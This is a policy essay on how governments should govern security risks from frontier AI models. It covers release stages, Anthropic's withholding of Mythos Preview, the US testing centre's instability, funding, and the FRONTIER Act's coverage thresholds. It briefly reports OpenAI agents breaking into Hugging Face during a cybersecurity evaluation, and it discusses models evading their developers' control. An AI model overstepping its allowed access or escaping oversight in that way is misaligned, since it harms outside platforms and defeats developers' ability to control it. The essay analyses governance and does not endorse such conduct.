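# Institutional design for governing security risks from frontier AI models

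## Security risks from frontier models and why governments need an institution for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind), lead the field, followed by other developers in the United States and China. Their models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help an attacker. Since 2023, governments have been deciding who should test the models for such abilities, what developers must disclose, and who may stop a release.

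The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the definition a "moving relative benchmark". A model can therefore leave the category just because better ones have come out, while keeping whatever dangerous abilities it had. Just Security, an online law journal, dismisses the term as jargon with a "sketchy origin story". The complaint has some force for anyone drafting a statute, who needs a fixed definition, but the term does identify the models whose abilities outsiders have had the least time to study.

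Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, so the weights are a target for theft.

A frontier model poses a security risk when it could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, when somebody could steal it, or when it might act outside its developer's control. This definition excludes bias and job loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as mass job displacement. Security risks fall in the first two classes and job loss in the third. Whichever class bias belongs to, its harm, like that of job loss, builds up over many ordinary uses, where statisticians can measure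 it and courts can respond. A single attack may do most of its harm before anyone has measured it, and a detailed public account of the danger can help the next attacker. The boundary between security risks and other harms is a little blurred. For example, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body for testing advanced AI, listed large-scale disinformation alongside biological and chemical science among the abilities to test.

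According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers' own reports and the British and American testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. That is a judgement about the future, and much of the disagreement over institutions is about how much a government should build on it.

### From training to published weights

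What a government can do about a model depends on how far the model has travelled from its developer.

During training, the weights sit on computers under the developer's control, and a state with the legal authority could ask for almost anything, including notice of the training run, protection against theft, or even a halt. But little is known about the model's capabilities at that stage, because developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it after training. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, to break into computer systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that this skill emerged from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

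Next the developer's own staff and software start using the model. An order to stop would still be fully effective, but officials may not know there is anything to stop. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a public launch produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal use produces none of these, and regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Even at this stage, a thief could steal the weights, or the model could act beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

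Some developers then give selected organisations, called trusted partners, access to the model before its public release. The developer can revoke any partner's access. A government can ask to become a partner, run its own tests, and press for a say in who the other partners are.

Public release usually means a hosted service, in which users send requests over the internet to a model that stays on computers the developer controls or rents. The developer can watch for misuse, add blocks or switch the model off. A government can also force a model offline. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls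 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with a model, such as compiling a list of flaws in someone else's software. The licence requirement was also an export control, and export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

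The last stage is publishing the weights, after which anyone can download the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can then recall the model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. Khawam thinks export controls can still help at certain chokepoints, but the developer has lost control. Someone who steals the model at any stage can use it in much the same way. The government's remaining work is mostly preparation, which means warning the people at risk and helping them repair their systems.

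The power to act is therefore greatest when there is little evidence to guide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma" in which abilities change quickly, evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect, and waiting for conclusive proof can leave a society exposed. Testing before release aims to gather some of the evidence early enough for it to be used.

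### The announcement of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

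Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills, and Anthropic was more worried about the second. Carlini and colleagues asked the company's previous model to build attacks from flaws it had found in Firefox, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to join the pieces of an attack into a complete one as the main concern in internal testing.

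Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had comparable models. By most accounts this was responsible, but it depended heavily on one company's judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, says that internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind the company had held for any model. A footnote adds that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework (a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk). Anthropic went further than its own rules required, so another developer with similar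 rules might have released the same model without breaking them.

Governments had some knowledge of Claude Mythos Preview, but it began with Anthropic's decision to share. Anthropic gave outside testers, including government organisations, access to the model, and Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings for the American and British governments. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which OODA Loop reproduced.

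By June, a public version of a Mythos model, Claude Fable 5, was on sale, and the Commerce Department then restricted it. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals who want the stronger cyber abilities with fewer blocks. The company runs the scheme and handles the applications.

### Three reasons for a public institution

The first reason people give is that developers know far more than the state. In 2023 the UK government observed that the companies building the leading models did most of the evaluations themselves, without a common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Mythos Preview is an example, even though Anthropic published a great deal about it. Carlini and colleagues could describe only a small fraction of what they had found, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and they conceded that this made some of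 their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, so that readers could later confirm that the company had held the evidence at the time. This is a sensible approach for the public, but a government that has to decide within days whether its banks are exposed needs someone with the right expertise to examine the evidence immediately and in secret.

The second reason is that an attack harms people who bought nothing from the model's developer, which economists call an externality. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes how attackers with such a model could freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take telecommunications offline. Because most of this harm falls on others, developers have weak private incentives to prevent it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains for AI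 in general. They still have some incentive. Anthropic, for example, held back a product it could have sold and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the defensive work. But a rival that chose to sell such a product would collect the revenue while most of the harm fell on others.

Liability rules are a possible alternative to a new institution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that where the harm to outsiders is large and they cannot see how good a firm's precautions are, disclosure will not be enough and liability rules must restore the firm's incentive to take care. Liability probably does less for security risks than for most harms, because the damage from one attack could exceed everything the developer owns, and a victim may be unable to show which model the attacker used. These are reasons to check precautions before an attack as well as to sue after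 one, and the checks require an institution to carry them out.

The third reason is secrecy. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, since these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". A tester can't judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear or biological weapon would work without knowing what works, and states have good grounds for keeping that knowledge from private companies. The argument is strong for these weapons but weaker for cyber attacks. Anthropic's engineers discovered what Mythos Preview could do to a browser without using state secrets. A government may know things about its own networks or its adversaries' methods that would improve a cyber test, but private testers can learn a lot without them.

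These reasons support a competent public tester with access to models and classified knowledge, but they do not settle whether that body should also decide on releases. The UK government said that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for any release decision. By contrast, *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for overseeing developers by contract, concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need statute. It concedes that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a laboratory told to stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

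### Resilience instead of control?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what anyone can achieve by keeping models out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today". Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, for instance through sturdier infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which includes electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies. In a later guide on the AI as Normal Technology site, they presented resilience as their answer to both potentially catastrophic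 and more diffuse risks.

There is good evidence for the premise about availability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, though the gap varies between abilities. If that held for hacking, anyone could download a model comparable to the April version of Mythos Preview starting sometime between July 2026 and April 2027. Restricting a frontier model would then delay wide access to its hacking abilities by months. Restriction also hampers defence, because allied defenders need the same abilities that justify it, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out.

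But months can matter a great deal, by Kapoor and colleagues' own argument. They hold that the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. If organisations such as hospitals and software maintainers adapt slowly, extra time is worth more to them, and the essay grants that slowing the pace of change can provide it. Anthropic's decision in April fits this reading. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run but possibly attackers in the short run. The company withheld the model so that defenders could start first, using control to support resilience.

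The conflict with building an institution is therefore narrower than the word "instead" suggests. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability in need of serious reform, and a testing body that warns a software maker about a new kind of attack is doing resilience work. The disagreement is over priorities. In their view, an agency would be wrong to spend its whole budget on approving releases and leave nothing for defenders. That criticism is convincing for cyber attacks, where defenders can fix the vulnerability. It seems less convincing for biological attacks, because nobody can protect a whole population quickly.

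The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, raises a more hostile objection. It argues that no new law is needed, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, already evaluates models before release on a voluntary basis, and developers could agree to hand over markedly stronger models a few weeks early. It also warns that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power. The June restriction on Anthropic makes this warning hard to dismiss. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", resting on no formal test or agreed threshold, and noted that the government's existing quarrel with the company left its motive in doubt. But the government imposed the restriction with export controls it already had. The power to restrict a model, and the temptation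 to misuse that power, therefore existed without a new institution, and declining to write rules for the power would leave it in place.

### Six questions to put to any country

A framework is stable if its rules keep working and keep the same meaning when the government, the leading developers or the technology changes. It is transparent if outsiders can find out what the rules are, who applies them and the reasons for a decision, except for details that would help an attacker.

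Six requirements follow, and each makes a question that one can ask of any national arrangement:

1. Legal footing: does the framework rest on law that a new government cannot cancel with a signature, and can officials update its technical parts without starting again?
2. Coverage: do the rules say which models and developers they reach, including models in internal use and models with published weights?
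3. Mandate: which body is responsible, for which risks, and does it have the expertise and independence for the job?
4. Testing: can competent testers examine a model early and deeply enough to matter, whether or not the developer feels like cooperating?
5. Disclosure: what must developers tell the state and the public, and what must the state tell developers and the public in return?
6. Bounded power to restrict: who may delay, limit or withdraw a model, on what evidence and for how long, and who can overturn the decision?

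## Legal footing: how a framework survives changes of government and technology

Stability means the state treats like cases alike, whichever government is in office and whenever the case comes up. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models a year apart, under different presidents. In a stable framework, both face the same tests and consequences unless a published rule change explains the difference.

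Rules can change without becoming unstable in this sense. If officials raise a threshold for everybody, after notice and with reasons, they still treat like cases alike. A rule that never changes may be less consistent. For example, if a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, two equally dangerous models can fall on opposite sides of that line simply because one came later, when training methods had improved.

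The American government's conduct in the summer of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this definition. The Commerce Department made Anthropic apply for a licence, while officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. The models may have differed enough to justify the different treatment, but outsiders could not tell because the government had not published its order to Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out.

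### Statute or executive discretion?

Advocates of putting a framework into statute usually argue that developers plan and invest far ahead, that rules based on executive discretion can change without notice, and that companies expecting such changes cooperate and disclose less. If all of this is true, a statute gives the state better information and treats companies more fairly.

Developers plan hardware far ahead, because they have to commit to chips and data centres before they know what the trained model will be able to do. Release cycles are shorter. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to a public version in about two months. A company working at that speed can probably adapt to a new reporting form within weeks, but a ban on a finished model costs it much more, because it has already paid for the training.

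Discretionary rules can change without notice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the letter of 12 June as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models, made through action against a single company. Policy can also change without an election. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the Commerce Department's announcement of new testing agreements in May a sharp change from the same White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. A statute makes rules more stable only as far as it limits what officials can do. The June letter rested on a statute, but a statute that lets an official act against one company by unpublished letter provides little more stability than an executive order.

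The claim about cooperation is the weakest of the three. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the May agreements although no law obliged them to. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testers more money and support. Companies may even cooperate with an unpredictable government because it can hurt them. Still, signing an agreement is different from volunteering bad news. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says the June letter came after an American company warned senior officials about a bypass method that researchers had identified. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a reason to keep quiet. It's plausible that developers would do so, but this is an inference from incentives, and the visible evidence is of companies cooperating.

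The case for a statute therefore depends mainly on equal treatment and on whether testers can keep working when the government changes.

### Keeping a statute up to date

Opponents of legislation object that statutes quickly become outdated as AI models change. A legislator writing in early 2023 would have had chatbots in mind, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's platform. A law that listed the tests to run or the abilities to look for would soon have been wrong.

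The best approach is for Congress to fix who decides, by what procedure and by what date, and leave test methods, thresholds and reporting forms to officials who revise them on a schedule. This returns some discretion to the officials, so the procedure has to limit it by requiring them to publish proposed changes, take comments, give reasons, and apply each new rule to every developer from a stated date. Congress also has to delegate this authority explicitly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency that updates a threshold under vague wording may lose in court.

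Whether the division works depends on the details of drafting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would give officials 180 days to write its main regulations. It would also let them raise the amount of training computation above which a model counts as frontier, but not lower it. If models below that threshold turned out to be dangerous, officials could not lower it to cover them until Congress changed the law.

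Another way to keep a law current is to give it an expiry date. The same two representatives' earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state laws on AI model development. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the clause would lapse three years after enactment. An expiry date forces Congress to review the law, but the framework then depends on Congress acting in time. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, was due to expire in 2025, and the 2026 draft included a section to extend it to 2035.

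A gentler option is to schedule a review without making the whole law depend on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger federal testing centre, recommends authorising the centre for five years at first, having Congress's auditors assess it in the third year, and later making its core functions permanent. This seems the better design for a testing body, whose staff would otherwise start to look for other jobs as the expiry date approached.

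### The American testers, 2023 to 2026

The United States has already run an AI evaluation body without a statute. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at his direction the following month (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The institute continued, but it had lost the presidential order behind its work, and no act of Congress required the government to keep it.

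In February 2025 the administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift of focus towards the potential of commercial AI, although the centre would still evaluate AI systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

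The changes came faster in 2026. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the web pages describing its new testing agreements. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August asking him to justify these events and complaining that the centre had no permanent leader, which was still the case in November.

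Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from June, the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews during implementation of Executive Order 14409, which gives classified cyber testing to other agencies. Some members of the president's party also objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public comparisons had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models.

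The halt was apparently not complete. Khanna cites a July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the centre and its British counterpart. The centre's own NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out on 16 June. By November, however, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

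On 29 September the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI became CAISSI, hence the long new name on that web page. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

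The centre's technical testing continued through the change of government, according to two people who described its work to Transformer in July. Many had not expected this in early 2025. But officials changed the centre's name, leadership, publishing policy and reporting line without a vote in Congress. A developer dealing with the centre had little basis for predicting who would read the test results or whether the public would see them.

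### What a statute would protect

Several bills would give the centre a firmer legal basis. *S. 3952* (Young, Cantwell and colleagues, 2026) is a bipartisan Senate bill on AI standards, put forward in February. *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a broader House bill from April, includes a section on the centre. In June the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to none. It would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It also provides for a study of whether to make the centre a separate agency within the Commerce Department, with recommendations to Congress on its powers and funding.

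A statute of this kind would make it harder to abolish the centre or strip it of its duties, since its present responsibilities, including managing voluntary testing agreements, have no basis in legislation. Congress could also require the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, and set a deadline for filling the directorship. Both clauses would have been directly relevant to the events of 2026.

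Even a good statute leaves the executive a lot of room. A president can still choose a weak director or ignore the centre's advice, as seems to have happened in June, when the centre tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline and had little influence on the outcome. A statute doesn't guarantee funding either. NIST has had a basis in law since 1901, yet the administration asked Congress to cut its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. Political support can provide much of what a statute would, for as long as that support lasts. Like CAISI, the British institute has no statute, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

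### Paying for the testers

American agencies get most of their money in two steps. An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend on a programme, and an appropriation then provides the money, normally for one year. Most of the larger sums in the debate over CAISI are authorisations or proposals, which the centre cannot spend.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
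| Appropriation | up to $10 million | fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
| Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million in total | two years | Transformer |
| Administration's request | $28 million | fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| Authorisation in the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | fiscal 2027–2032 | Roll Call |
| Authorisation in the Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year, plus fees | 2027–2029 | Office of Representative Trahan |
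| Estimated cost of an enlarged centre | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | not fixed | Federation of American Scientists |

The appropriation is tiny even within NIST's budget. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts that budget at $1.85 billion for the year, with $55 million for AI research and measurement. ABC News calculates that the centre gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the centre's, which is consistent with ABC's figure once the loan is counted. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

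Even supporters have struggled to raise the figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the sponsor of the AI Security and Innovation Act, called its $20 million a year "insufficient", offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

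Annual appropriations have the merit of making elected politicians review the body every year, which lets them correct it, but they arrive late. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its funding bills for that year until 12 November. When Congress misses the start of a year, agencies usually run on stopgap money at about the previous year's rate and cannot begin new programmes. A centre that hoped to grow from $11 million to $28 million would have to postpone hiring while developers continued to release models.

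Multi-year funding suits the work better. The Federation of American Scientists wants 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from a hostile state. Under its schedule, construction would start only 12 to 18 months into the programme. Nobody can sensibly plan such a building, or persuade an engineer to leave a well-paid job for it, when the funding may end the next autumn. Multi-year funding would weaken Congress's control, which the federation would offset with annual reports and the third-year audit. Authorising $20 million a year until 2032 would not guarantee funding for several years, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money each time.

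The third option is to charge developers fees. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI charge the private verifiers it licensed and frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Fees put the cost on the companies whose products create the work, and income can grow with the number of models. But a testing body that depended on three leading companies for its salaries might hesitate to displease them, especially if a company could negotiate its contribution or stop paying. That risk would be considerably lower if Congress set the fee by formula and companies owed it whatever their test results. Fees also don't necessarily free an agency from annual appropriations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend.

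Multi-year appropriations could sensibly fund permanent staff and secure computing, with a fixed levy that rises with the number of models to fund testing. A testing body could then lose one source of funding without closing.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

The FRONTIER Act shows that a statute can give a framework a secure legal basis but very little practical support. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of nearly everything. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' frontier AI frameworks, set up the licensing of independent verification organisations (private bodies that would check developers' risk controls), and create confidential channels for incident reports. The office would then review submissions from developers and verifiers, including unredacted versions of documents that the public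 sees only in part.

Critics object that the bill barely provides for this office. A single line in the definitions section creates it, and no section sets out how it should work. The bill authorises no appropriation, grants no special power to hire experts, and allows only very limited fees. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill also doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office would apparently have to recruit its own experts while CAISI's worked elsewhere in the same department.

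The earlier draft makes this criticism hard to answer, because it gave similar duties to a CAISI established in law, with $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The sponsors may restore some of this before the bill passes. If they don't, the most likely result is missed deadlines. Developers would then have legal duties without the regulations that explain them, and officials would have to decide case by case, which is the kind of discretion a statute should limit.

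## Coverage: which models and developers the rules should reach

Legislators can bring a model or developer under the rules based on the computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured ability, or an official's decision to name the model or developer. Each of these triggers can miss dangerous models, and recent American proposals mostly combine two or more.

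### Four triggers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough proxy for ability, because using the same method with more compute usually produces a more capable model. Its main advantage is that developers know roughly what the total will be before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

The easiest way to stay under a compute threshold is to find a more efficient training method, which developers want to do anyway. Developers could also take advantage of unclear counting rules. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts as two operations and some sources count as one. If the law doesn't specify which count to use, a developer could cut its reported compute by up to half by choosing the lower one. A developer could also have a large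 model write training material for a smaller one, and count only the smaller one's training.

Revenue and spending measure the company instead of the model. Officials can check them at any time. A rule based on them can cover everything a rich company builds, including models it never sells, and it spares universities and start-ups. A company can avoid the rule by moving research into a separate firm, unless the law combines the accounts of companies under common control. The rule also misses a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

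An ability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests. US Executive Order 14409 uses one, with a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Ability tracks the danger most directly, but nobody can measure it until the model is at least partly trained. A developer can stay below the threshold by testing half-heartedly, for instance by giving the model too little time or too few tools. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

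Pretraining loss is a possible compromise between measuring compute and measuring ability. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as writing code. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. A regulator could therefore measure loss early but would miss whatever reinforcement learning added.

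Designation means an official names a model or a developer. The Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic, which named two models, is an example. Officials can designate a model at any time, including for dangers that no formula anticipated. Developers have no threshold to stay under, but they can lobby officials or keep quiet about a model that officials have not heard of. Designation is also the least predictable trigger, unless the law sets out criteria and requires officials to give reasons.

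### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train one. The bill then sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

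According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish a report when it releases a frontier model. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework and pay for an annual audit, and very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation.

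The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting themselves up. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, though a court might well read it more broadly.

The purpose of the thresholds is to capture developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

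- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

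This definition covers the worst security risks but can exclude other serious ones. A hundred attacks on separate hospitals, each costing $50 million, would do $5 billion of damage and might still not count, because no single incident passed the threshold. The definition also applies only to frontier models, so even a very dangerous model cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

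### Most Claude models fall below the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to an early December company statement reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this group included models that had advanced the frontier. Many models in the group used far less than 10^26 operations.

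The comparison with the bill only works if both count the same computation. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Anthropic's figure apparently does the same. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The two may still differ when a developer makes a new model by continuing to train an old one. The bill would apparently also count the computation used to train the old model, but it is unclear whether Anthropic does.

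Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out two possible exceptions. Anthropic's strongest public models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations in training. If so, Anthropic would be a frontier developer, but it could still release its other models without the public report, because the reporting duty applies to each frontier model separately.

The bill would easily cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model. McCandlish says outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's figures, and they may have done the same here, but even a fivefold overestimate would leave Astra above the threshold. Two competing companies could therefore have different duties for similar products because one trains more efficiently.

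Officials could do little about this, since the bill lets them raise the threshold but not lower it. There is a reasonable case for raising it, because the computation behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and a fixed number would gradually bring in many ordinary models. But better methods are a reason to lower it. Nesov gives an example in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is not "greater than" the threshold. These inputs are guesses, but it is clear enough that better methods reduce the computation needed to match an existing model.

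The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, handles this better. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions, according to its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature expected the definitions to need updating, and its *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

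### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years trains a model using 8 × 10^25 operations. The model turns out to be as good at breaking into computer systems as any on the market.

| Trigger | Rule | Does the rule cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | No, the total is 20% below the line |
| Revenue and spending | The FRONTIER Act's very large tier | No, the company is rich enough but the model is not a frontier model |
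| Ability | A threshold for cyber skills | Yes, once someone has tested the model |
| Designation | An official names the model | Yes, if an official knows about it and decides to act |

The developer's wealth does not bring the model under the bill, because the bill's size tests apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. If this company never has, it has no duties under the bill. If it has, a verifier would examine its general risk management, but the company could still sell the new model without publishing a report on it. The company also would not have to report a theft of the model's weights.

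The Secretary of Commerce also could not stop the model with one of the bill's emergency orders, which apply only to frontier models. But the bill would give frontier models some protection by making those orders the only way for federal officials to restrict them on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one in June would then be much harder to defend if it targeted a frontier model. A model below the threshold would not have this protection, so officials could still try to use export controls against it.

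The model's status can also change. If the developer adds more than 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, possibly months after customers started using it.

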